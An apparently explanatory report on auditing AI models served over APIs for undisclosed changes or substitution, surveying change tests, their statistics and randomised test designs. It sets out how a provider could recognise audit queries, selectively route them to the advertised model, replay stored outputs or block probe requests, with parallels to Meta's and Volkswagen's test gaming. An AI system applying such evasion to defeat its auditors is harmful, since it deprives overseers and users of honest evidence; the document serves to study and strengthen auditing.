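# Randomised evaluation designs for detecting changes in AI models when the provider can foresee the test

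## What can a provider foresee about a test, and why does that matter?

Most people who use a large language model have no copy of it. They send text to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. The company can change what runs on those servers at any time without changing the model's name. A change test is an attempt to detect such a change from the outside. The tester asks the model questions, compares the answers with earlier ones or with those of a trusted copy, and decides whether the difference is more than chance. In a randomised design, the tester chooses the questions or when to ask them at random, so that the company cannot easily prepare.

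In a change test, the *provider* is the company that serves the model over the API, whether as its developer, a reseller or a host. The *auditor* is the outside party that queries the model to find out whether it has changed. Most problems with change tests arise because the provider receives every query the auditor sends.

### What an API hides

An auditor sees the text a model produces and, on some services, log probabilities, the numerical likelihoods that the model gives to each word fragment it might produce next. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven services in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 log probabilities at each position, while four services, including Anthropic's, returned none. No service reveals the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the software that runs it. Providers can also restrict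 what auditors see. After researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities through one API setting, several large providers removed or restricted that setting.

A provider can change a model in several ways while keeping its name. It may load new weights, from either a successor version or a smaller, cheaper model in the same family. It may quantise the old weights, storing each number at lower precision to save memory. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning on one kind of text tends to affect the model's output on other kinds too. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code, and its continuations of Wikipedia passages also changed. After 42 training steps, their test detected this change more than half the time.

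Two further kinds of change do not alter the weights. One is a change to the system prompt, the hidden instruction that a provider places before the user's text. When Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three models from other companies that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable. The other is a change to routing, which determines which model answers each request. A provider under heavy load may send some requests to a less busy variant, or it may deliberately mix models, so that a request reaches the advertised model with probability p and a cheaper one with probability 1 − p.

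*Substitution* means serving a model other than the one claimed, for some or all requests. It need not involve deceit, and a change test cannot distinguish a cost-cutting swap from a botched software update.

### Developers and resellers

An auditor testing a reseller or host can usually find a standard of comparison elsewhere. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can store them and run them as a *reference model*, a model known not to have changed. Gao and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 with four Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 of 31 commercial endpoints had a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

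If the weights are secret, an auditor can still put the same questions to the provider and to the developer's own API, and compare the answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for what they call shadow APIs, which are resellers that sell access to closed models on their own credentials and do not document where requests go. They excluded channels that disclose their upstream route, such as Azure OpenAI and OpenRouter. They found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to specially written prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that a failed fingerprint check supports a charge of substitution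 but does not prove it. An endpoint that passes one week may also fail the next.

When a developer serves its own closed model, nobody else holds the weights, so the auditor can only compare the model with its own past behaviour. The developer can also train the next version on the questions it has received, which a provider that only forwards requests cannot do. The system may also change during the study. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that the algorithm changed without notice partway through a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook.

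### The test as a choice between two hypotheses

An *item* is one test question or task with its scoring rule. The *pool* is all the items from which the auditor draws. A *held-out pool* is one that the auditor keeps from the public and out of training data. A *form* is the set of items used on one occasion.

Write P(y|x) for the probability that the original model answers prompt x with text y, and Q(y|x) for the same probability under whatever the API serves today. Gao and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues after them, set the test up as a choice:

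- H0 (no change): P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for the prompts from which the auditor samples.
- H1 (change): P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x) for at least some of those prompts.

H1 is so broad that a move to lower-precision arithmetic makes it true, even if no user could notice the change. A test that compares only scores is coarser, because two models can get the same number of questions right while giving different answers.

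Two numbers describe how good a test is. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of reporting a change when there is none, and *power* is the probability of reporting a change of a given size when there is one. Suppose a model is known to answer 80% of a certain kind of item correctly. The auditor asks 100 such items and decides beforehand to report a decline if the model gets 72 or fewer right. If each answer is an independent draw, an unchanged model scores that low about 3.4% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The power is about 70% if the model's true rate has dropped to 70%, but only 28% if it has dropped to 75%. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more real declines, while asking more items would let the auditor improve both.

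A provider that can recognise test questions can use *selective routing*, which means sending suspected test queries to the claimed model and other queries to a substitute. For example, the substitute might get 70% of questions right, and the provider might recognise a random half of the auditor's items. The auditor then sees a model that seems to be right 75% of the time, and the test's power falls from 70% to 28%. If the provider recognises every item, the auditor tests only the original model, so H0 is true on the test even though everybody else gets the substitute. The chance of an alarm falls back to 3.4%, and adding items cannot raise the power above the false-alarm rate.

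### Five levels of foresight

How much of this a provider can do depends on what it knows in advance.

1. The exact items. A provider that has the questions, from a public benchmark or its own logs, can train on them or prepare answers. It can also compare each incoming prompt with its list and route the matches. Cai and colleagues describe how simple the matching is: a hash or a string comparison will do.
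2. The kind of item. The provider has not seen tomorrow's questions but expects, say, multiple-choice medicine, or prompts asking the model what it is. It can flag anything that resembles them, for instance by measuring how close a prompt's numerical representation lies to those of known test questions.
3. The schedule. If the auditor tests on the first Monday of each month, the provider can serve the advertised model on that day and the cheaper one on the others. It need not read a single prompt.
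4. The auditor's account. An API key, a payment card or a network address can tie queries to the auditor, and the provider can route the whole account. Fresh items give no protection here.
5. The history of past tests. Old logs, once the provider knows which entries came from an auditor, reveal the style of the items, the rhythm of the testing and the accounts behind it. The provider can also keep the old model's answers and replay them.

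The fourth level is clearest in a *declared audit*, where the provider knows the audit is taking place and can identify its queries. Godinot and colleagues observe that regulators' audits are typically declared or easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by not contacting the resellers during measurement, because contact could have changed how the endpoints behaved.

A provider can rely on an imprecise test detector, because mistaking an ordinary user's question for a test only means giving that user the model they paid for. A crude filter that sends 5% of all traffic to the advertised model, including every test query, still leaves 95% of the savings from using a cheaper model. An auditor's errors are much more damaging, since a false accusation can end its credibility.

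### Two cases from outside AI

Internal documents obtained by Reuters show how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, prepared for a regulator's test of its advertisements (Carrier Management, 2025). In 2024 Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements by typing keywords into Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion if done worldwide. Its staff understood that the regulators were using the searches as a "simple test". They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. By the end they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none for four days running. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements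 were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule.

Meta had foreseen the exact items from a history of past searches. It then moved to the second level of foresight. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Interaksyon, quotes an internal document about a keyword list for each country meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". Staff also made the system re-check every advertisement that appeared in a new search, so even an unpredicted query would return cleaner results the next time.

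Meta denies that any of this was misleading. Its spokesman pointed out that the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The deletions did help some users. But the searches had worked as a test because their results were representative of the advertisements nobody had looked up. Once Meta was choosing what to delete by keyword, a clean result was little evidence about advertisements that those keywords didn't find.

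Volkswagen installed software in about 590,000 diesel vehicles sold in the United States that detected an emissions test and switched the full pollution controls on only while the test ran, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess by measuring emissions on the road, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that only nonstandard testing could have revealed it. In a letter to manufacturers, EPA (2015) announced extra tests under ordinary driving conditions. One of its officials refused to describe the tests, saying "They don't need to know," as reported in Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*. Within weeks, California's air regulator had found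 the same behaviour in two more models by using its own unfamiliar driving cycles, as CARB (2015) informed the company.

### The missing baseline

The emissions regulators could invent new tests freely because they measured nitrogen oxides in grams against a legal limit, and emissions of up to 40 times that limit stand out even on a route that nobody has driven before. An auditor of language models cannot do this as easily, because a score of 74% on a new set of questions means very little until someone knows how hard the questions are.

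The auditor needs a *baseline*, meaning answers or scores recorded from the model before the suspected change. This is easy with public weights, because the auditor can run new items on the stored copy at any time. With a closed model, the baseline has to come from the same API at an earlier date, which Gao and colleagues allow for. Once the developer retires that version, outsiders usually can no longer query it.

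Let s(M, F) be the expected score of model M on form F. In spring the auditor measured s(old, A). In autumn, wanting items that the provider could not have prepared for, it measures s(new, B). The difference splits into two parts:

s(new, B) − s(old, A) = [s(new, B) − s(old, B)] + [s(old, B) − s(old, A)]

The first bracket is the change in the model, which the auditor wants to measure. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two forms. Both contain s(old, B), the old model's score on the new items, which nobody outside the company can now measure. A three-point gain could therefore mean that the model improved, that it stayed the same and the new form was easier, or that it got worse and an easier form hid the decline. Tests on whole answers are even less useful here, because the statistic that Gao and colleagues use compares two answers only when they respond to the same prompt,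 and the two forms share no prompts.

If the auditor instead repeats form A, it has a baseline for comparison, but the provider received every item on the form when the auditor recorded that baseline. *Exposure*, the extent to which the provider or the public has already seen an item, begins with the first use, even if the auditor keeps the pool secret from everyone else. Running the whole pool through the model on the first day would give every item a baseline but would also show every item to the provider. The auditor can still hope that the provider does not know which of its millions of logged requests were test items.

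As a partial remedy, the auditor can run both forms on a stored reference model and use the difference in scores to estimate the second bracket. This assumes that items which are harder for one model are about as much harder for the other. Another partial remedy, borrowed from educational testing, is to repeat a few *anchor items* across forms, so that a statistical step called *linking* can put the scores from different forms on one scale. Only the anchors then have a direct before-and-after comparison, and the provider has had the chance to see them before.

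## How well do existing change tests work against a provider that resists them?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. When asked whether a number is prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

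But every number on that test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime". On a list of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, even if neither can tell primes from composites. Most of the collapse was therefore a change in the default answer. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers in a later version of the paper, the fall was smaller, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of it to the June version less often following instructions to reason step by step.

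The prime-number task worked as a change test because the two versions answered differently, though its score wasn't a good measure of ability. OpenAI had released the versions as separate models, so the task wasn't a search for hidden changes. To catch an unannounced change, an auditor has to test repeatedly, and benchmarks are expensive to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

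Most newer tests check only whether the model's answers, or the probabilities behind them, follow a different distribution from before, not whether the answers are right.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues' test compares the full text of answers. In their main experiments, they asked the model to continue 25 Wikipedia excerpts, each 100 characters long. For each prompt, they collected about ten answers from the API and about ten from the reference model, each up to 50 tokens (word fragments) long.

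To compare two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count k. If y and y′ are answers from the reference model, and z and z′ are answers from the API, the distance between the two models is

D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E means the average over many pairs. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two API answers also agree at 12, and a reference answer agrees with an API answer at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the API serves the reference model, all three averages are the same and D is zero apart from chance. Statisticians call D the maximum mean discrepancy. To find out how large chance alone could make it, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute D after each shuffle. The auditor then reports a change if the real D is larger than, say,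 95% of the shuffled ones.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models that they had quantised or watermarked. (A watermark alters a model's word choices so that its text can be traced later.) With 250 answers and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was storing the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which few users would notice. Replacing the model with a different one was easier to detect. In simulation, the test detected every such swap except those between some Llama models, which it detected about three times in four.

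Gao and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% for their audit of 31 commercial endpoints. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, so that ordinary half-precision serving would not count as a change. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Amazon's service also failed several tests, while the endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra and Together all passed. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

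A large distance between two endpoints does not necessarily mean that one serves a worse model. On a set of programming problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between endpoints' accuracies. Some pairs were far apart because both endpoints failed at the problems, but in different ways.

A single audit of this kind is cheap. The Wikipedia version cost $0.14 on the most expensive endpoint. But Chauvin and colleagues estimate that sampling one model hourly for this test would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

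### Tracking a single token

Chauvin and colleagues' own method costs $0.14 a year on the same assumptions. The auditor sends the prompt "x", requests one token of output, and records the log probabilities that the API returns with it.

An unchanged model does not return exactly the same log probabilities each time, because they depend slightly on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. So the auditor averages them. If a̅ᵢ⁽¹⁾ is the average log probability of token i over the earlier requests and a̅ᵢ⁽²⁾ is its average over the later ones, the test statistic is

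S = (1/n) Σᵢ |a̅ᵢ⁽¹⁾ − a̅ᵢ⁽²⁾|,

where n is the number of different tokens that appear in the lists. Shuffling the requests between the two groups again shows how large S would be by chance. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a comparison of ten requests with ten others takes 20 hours to collect.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which produces 58 altered versions of a model, some with a single step of fine-tuning and others with many of their weights deleted or scrambled. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each test by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878,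 and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670.

The inventors of the winning method produced these figures, on a benchmark that they designed around small changes. Gao and colleagues' test would do much better at detecting a full model swap. Even so, log probabilities carry more information than the tokens drawn from them. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step did.

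Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They could not know when a model had changed, so they set a strict threshold, flagging a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They counted 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or roughly one change per endpoint every 14 months. Two of the 37 also appeared on the paid version of the same endpoint, so there were slightly fewer separate events. Another was probably a superficial change to how tokens are converted to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. They detected no changes at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI.

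Of the 37, 34 were on open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The causes of these well-documented shifts in output are therefore mostly unknown.

The method's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

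*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement with a method called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). The method relies on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always picks the token with the highest internal score. For most prompts, one token scores well above the rest, so a small change to the model has no visible effect. But for some prompts, called *border inputs*, the top two tokens are nearly tied.

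If the scores of two leading tokens differ by g, and the other tokens are far behind, the first token appears with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. With an exact tie, p is 50% at any temperature. Now suppose a tiny change to the model raises g from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1, p moves to 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of queries to notice. At T = 0.01 it moves to 73%, and at T = 0.001 to more than 99.99%. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature falls towards zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change grows without limit if at least two tokens are tied for the lead, for almost every kind of small change. If one token leads alone, the ratio shrinks to zero.

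B3IT detects changes using border inputs, which produce more than one answer even at the lowest available temperature. To find them, an auditor sends many random inputs three times each at that temperature and keeps those whose answers vary. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs tested. The auditor then records how often each answer appears, and sends the same inputs again later to see whether the pattern has changed. On the TinyChange benchmark, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only text output. It was also run on 131 live endpoints from 34 providers.

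*Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin's summary of both projects, reports that B3IT also found undisclosed changes on live services. One change B3IT detected had been announced but was easy to miss. In January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model, so a program that used the old name would have started getting answers from the new model.

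Chauvin also reports that on many services, for reasons not yet understood, border inputs are either rarer or more common at a temperature of exactly zero than the trend at very low temperatures would predict. The theory describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero, so an auditor who sets it to zero is relying more on how well the method works in practice than on the proof.

### Fingerprints from simple choices

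Language models asked to pick a random number tend to favour certain numbers, which differ from model to model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use these differences to test relays, their word for resellers. They call the method distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA).

DFA uses five short prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, each asking the model to choose from a fixed set such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor sends each prompt to a trusted source of the model 1,000 times and stores the counts. To audit a relay, the auditor sends it each prompt 50 times, or 250 requests in all. For each prompt, a standard chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the relay were serving the same model.

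The five p-values then have to become one. DFA uses the Cauchy combination test, which computes

T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

for J prompts and converts T back into a single p-value. The tangent makes very small p-values count for far more than middling ones. If four prompts give p = 0.5 and the fifth gives p = 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005. One revealing prompt is enough to raise the alarm, even if the other four reveal nothing.

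Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, substituting each model for each of the others, for a total of 240 combinations. Even the hardest substitution to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, had an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four models they studied in most detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, averaged over honest service and the 15 possible substitutes. Each audit of those models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 for the stored counts.

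These results come from a controlled setting that included no suspected commercial relays. The method also has a serious problem with false accusations. Miao and colleagues changed only the model's settings or system prompt, as a relay might do for ordinary reasons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to reply in lowercase. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, which included giving it a persona. *AgentProv* (2026) raises the same concern about text-based tests in general, because a provider's system prompt can distort the answers so much that an honest provider appears to have swapped the model.

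A hidden system prompt is also a change, and a user may want to know about it. But an auditor who accuses a relay of substitution needs to rule out a hidden system prompt, which DFA cannot do. A dishonest relay can therefore answer the accusation by saying that it adds a system prompt.

Other tests compare what models know. KBF ("knowledge boundary as fingerprint"), which Fang, Feng and colleagues published in 2026, uses questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, where even similar models can be expected to differ. It also covers the case where a relay sends a constant share of requests to a substitute model. Miao and colleagues object that its decision rule is task-specific and has no single statistical interpretation when the differences are spread unevenly across the questions. In that case, an auditor would find it harder to state the false-alarm rate.

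### Compression and random mixing

In most of these experiments the provider does not try to hide the change. Cai and colleagues studied three ways a provider might hide it, which were serving a compressed version of the advertised model, random mixing and selective routing. They concluded that tests on text outputs need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. They were also pessimistic about tests on log probabilities, because these vary between runs even when the model is the same.

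The other experiments on compression partly support this. Gao and colleagues' test could detect heavier quantisation from 250 answers, but it had little power to detect the move to 16 bits and did poorly on the small alterations in TinyChange. A provider that wants to save money without being noticed does best with a substitute that closely resembles the original. This resemblance also limits the harm to users, though not always, because a model can behave almost identically on Wikipedia passages and worse on long or difficult tasks.

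Cai and colleagues' pessimism about log probabilities applies mainly when an auditor expects an exact match or compares an API with a copy running on different hardware. Log-probability tracking avoids much of this problem by comparing an endpoint with its own past behaviour and averaging over many requests. But it cannot distinguish a change of hardware from a change of model, so it is better suited to detecting that something has changed than to proving that the provider swapped the model.

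Random mixing makes any substitute harder to detect, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Let the original model's average score be μ and the substitute's be μ + δ. If the substitute provides a share s of the answers, the average that the auditor sees is

(1 − s)μ + s(μ + δ) = μ + sδ.

When the substitute handles only a share s of requests, the difference in average score shrinks from δ to sδ. The chance error in an average of n answers is about σ/√n, where σ is the spread of individual scores. The test's power depends on the size of the difference relative to this error, which is sδ√n/σ. To keep that ratio the same as s falls, n has to grow in proportion to 1/s². If the substitute handles 20% of requests, the auditor needs about 1/0.2² = 25 times as many queries as for a full substitution.

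Take the earlier example of a model that gets 80% of items right and a substitute that gets 70%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an auditor needs about 110 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a full swap. With 20% substitution, the score falls only to 78%, and the auditor needs about 2,500 items. (The ratio is 23 rather than 25 because the spread of the scores also changes a little.)

The same rule holds for Gao and colleagues' test. Their distance D is a squared quantity, so mixing multiplies it by s², while the chance error in D when the model hasn't changed shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An audit with 250 answers would therefore need about 6,250 to keep the same power against a 20% mixture. At the price of their most expensive Wikipedia audit, the cost would rise from $0.14 to $3.50, which is still affordable for an occasional audit. Detection is a bigger problem, because a provider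 can more easily notice thousands of similar queries.

The baseline has to grow as well. DFA compares 50 new answers per prompt with 1,000 stored ones, so the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/50 + 1/1,000 = 0.021. To make up for 20% substitution, this would have to fall to 0.021/25 = 0.00084. The stored answers alone contribute 0.001, so no number of new queries would be enough without a larger baseline. An auditor can't collect more baseline answers if the original model has been retired.

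Mixing can also happen by accident. Chauvin and colleagues note that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a test of average scores needs about 39 times as many queries as it would if every request were affected.

The 1/s² rule applies when the evidence is a shift in an average, but not when a single answer can reveal the substitute, for example because its log probabilities lie far outside the range that the original produces. The auditor then needs only one request to reach the substitute, which happens within n requests with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A 95% chance of reaching it takes 14 requests at a share of 20% and about 300 at 1%, whereas the rule for averages would multiply the number of queries by 10,000 at 1%. An auditor with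 access to log probabilities should therefore check individual values as well as averages. This helps less against a compressed copy of the original, whose values may all fall within the normal range.

An auditor who suspects mixing can also estimate how much there is. Miao and colleagues store counts for a list of candidate substitutes, then find the candidate and share that best fit the relay's answers. In simulations with an even mixture, the typical error in the estimated share was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. The simulations drew the relay's answers from the same stored counts used to interpret them. This leaves out the error in those counts, so a real audit would be less precise. The true substitute would also have to be on the list.

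### Selective routing

Miao and colleagues estimate the share of *audited* requests that went to the substitute. If a relay recognises the audit and sends all its requests to the advertised model, the best estimate is close to zero, no matter what other customers receive.

The dilution rule also applies here. If the provider recognises a fraction r of test queries and sends only those to the original model, the substitute answers the remaining 1 − r, and the auditor needs about 1/(1 − r)² times as many queries. That is 4 times as many if the provider recognises half the test queries, 25 times if it recognises 80%, and 400 times if it recognises 95%. No number of queries is enough if the provider recognises all of them, which is why Cai and colleagues turn to trusted hardware, which can attest to the software that a server is running.

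How easily a provider could recognise a test depends on what the auditor sends. Existing methods differ in how recognisable they are and in how much attention their developers give to the problem.

| Test | What the provider receives | What its developers write about recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | Several answers' worth of requests for each of 20–25 prompts, which the auditor can choose | Their main text does not discuss it |
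| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | The prompt "x", with one token of output and log probabilities | Providers could answer monitoring queries consistently or store old values, but would risk exposure |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues) | The same short inputs many times over, at the lowest temperature | Their formal test asks whether one model has changed between two dates, which leaves out routing by query |
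| DFA (Miao and colleagues) | Five fixed questions, 50 times each | Relays can recognise and reroute the questions, and dealing with this is future work |
| KBF (Fang and colleagues) | Questions near the limit of a model's knowledge | Routing may depend on how likely a request is to be an audit |

The cheapest tests are probably the easiest to recognise. Few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token back, or ask the same multiple-choice question 50 times. Gao and colleagues' test can use prompts from an auditor's real work, which would be harder to spot, but the auditor still has to repeat each one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test meant to avoid detectable query patterns, but it requires a local copy of the authentic model.

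Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that evasion would not be worth the risk for a provider. Storing old log probabilities for every possible prompt would take too much memory, and storing them for only a few short prompts would create inconsistencies with other prompts. If anyone found these inconsistencies, they would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is reasonable for large companies with a reputation to protect, but weaker for an anonymous reseller. It also assumes that somebody sends queries the provider does not recognise, since otherwise nobody would find the inconsistencies.

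If a test depends on an unusual kind of request, a provider can also make it impossible without deceiving anyone, by no longer accepting such requests. On 24 September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter now had to allow at least 16 tokens of output, which ruled out their one-token queries there. OpenAI's own API still accepted those queries. Chauvin and colleagues do not claim that the minimum was meant to block monitoring, and it could have many ordinary explanations.

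DFA's way of combining p-values gives some protection against a provider that recognises only part of a test. If a relay reroutes four of the five questions, the fifth can still produce an alarm. In practice this protection is weak, because the five questions are fixed and Miao and colleagues have published them in full, so a relay that has the list can recognise all five.

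## How can the items and the timing of a test be randomised?

### Draws from a pool

An auditor with a secret pool of 5,000 items can draw a new form of a few hundred items for each test. In a *simple random draw*, every possible form is equally likely, so the provider can't know beforehand which items will appear. After the test, though, the provider has the whole form in its logs and has a good idea of what the rest of the pool looks like.

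Random draws don't help with items that the provider has already prepared for. Suppose it has prepared for half the pool, either by training the new model on those items or by routing them to the old one. About half the items in any random form will then be prepared ones, so the visible change halves and, by the dilution rule, the test needs about four times as many items. For the earlier example of a drop from 80% to 70%, that means about 420 items instead of about 110. The evaluator can avoid prepared items by writing new ones and drawing only from those, but not by drawing more from the same pool.

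Forms also differ in difficulty by chance. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy half of a large pool right and 50% of the hard half. A random form of 100 items contains 50 hard ones on average, but the number typically varies by about five either way. That variation moves the expected score by about two points even when the model has not changed.

A *stratified draw* removes this variation by dividing the pool into groups and taking a fixed number of items from each. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) gives every model its own set of 1,000 questions from a private bank. It allocates about 100 questions to each of ten disciplines, divides each hundred among question types in proportion to the bank, and then draws at random within sub-disciplines. These quotas control for differences in difficulty between subjects, but not between items in the same subject. An auditor who has already measured each item's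 difficulty on a reference model can group the items by difficulty instead. However, a provider can look for fixed quotas, since few ordinary customers ask about the same ten subjects in the same proportions every month.

### Templates with random values

An auditor can also generate items on demand. A template might read: "A {vehicle} travels {a} km in {b} hours. How far does it travel in {c} hours at the same speed?" With 20 vehicles and 100 possible values for each number, the template gives 20 million questions, and a program can compute every answer. *LPDS* (2026) explains that *symbolic templates* record the variables, the constraints on them and the full reasoning procedure, so that every version of a problem has the same logic.

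A program derives its random choices from a starting number called a *seed*, and anyone who has both the program and the seed can recreate the test. The names and numbers are therefore unpredictable only if the seed is. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark built from 150 engineering templates, uses a private 128-bit seed, which has too many possible values for anyone to try them all. If an auditor chose a seed below a billion, a provider with the program could generate every possible test in advance. A template may also produce fewer distinct questions than expected. Of EngTrace's first 15,000 draws, 549 repeated a question.

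A provider that has received a few versions of a question can work out the template. It can write a search pattern that matches the fixed words and ignores the numbers, and route every match to the old model. It can also generate its own versions and train a substitute model on them. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) uses this technique to make training problems for small models. The substitute would do well on whatever numbers the auditor drew. It really could solve that kind of problem, but its score would be a poor guide to its performance on anything else.

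Changing the numbers in a problem can change its difficulty. In 92 of EngTrace's 150 templates, different versions require different reasoning paths, as can happen when another formula applies above some threshold. *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026) tested students on banks of physics problems meant to be equally hard. In 75% of the banks, a statistical test found no significant differences in difficulty. Yet within a typical bank, the share of students who solved each problem had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Some of that variation is chance, because a limited number of students attempted each problem.

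The students could practise on the full banks before the exam. Their average accuracy was 71.4%, which their instructor considered comparable to results on similar problems in earlier midterms. This is reassuring for exams taken by people, but a provider can train a model on every version of every problem.

More variants of a question are also a poor substitute for more templates, because a model tends to get variants of the same question right or wrong together. *ASyMOB* (2025) contains 35,368 variants of 100 mathematics questions, and its analysis suggests that they measure a model's score about as precisely as 1,440 independent questions would.

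*VAR-MATH* (2025) gives a model up to five versions of each problem and awards credit only if it solves them all. This guards against a model that has memorised one version. It also makes a decline look larger. If each answer is independent, a fall from 90% to 85% on single questions becomes a fall from 59% to 44% on sets of five. But the stricter score is noisier. Under the same assumption, an auditor would need about 50% more questions to detect the fall than with a plain average of the answers.

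Other methods recombine stored parts. *Encyclo-K* (2025) builds each question from several statements of fact, which its program can swap for others. If a pool held 1,000 statements and each question used five, there would be about 8 trillion combinations, but a provider would only need to teach its model the 1,000 statements. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, combine plain requests with complications such as length limits, then run each new item 40 times on each of nine reference models to estimate its difficulty. An auditor can use such estimates to match the difficulty of two test forms before the provider has seen either, if the reference models run somewhere the provider can't observe.

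### Programs that write whole problems

A generator can vary the logic of a problem as well as its numbers. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) describes one that writes small mysteries. It invents a hidden set of facts, such as which crate belongs to which person, and derives clues from them. A logic solver then proves that only one solution fits the clues and that removing any clue would allow a second. Finally, the program turns the clues into letters, receipts and logbook entries in one of five settings, such as a ship or a hotel. The problems have between 8 and 42 unknowns. Some versions state the question, while others tell the model only to work out from the documents what it has to solve.

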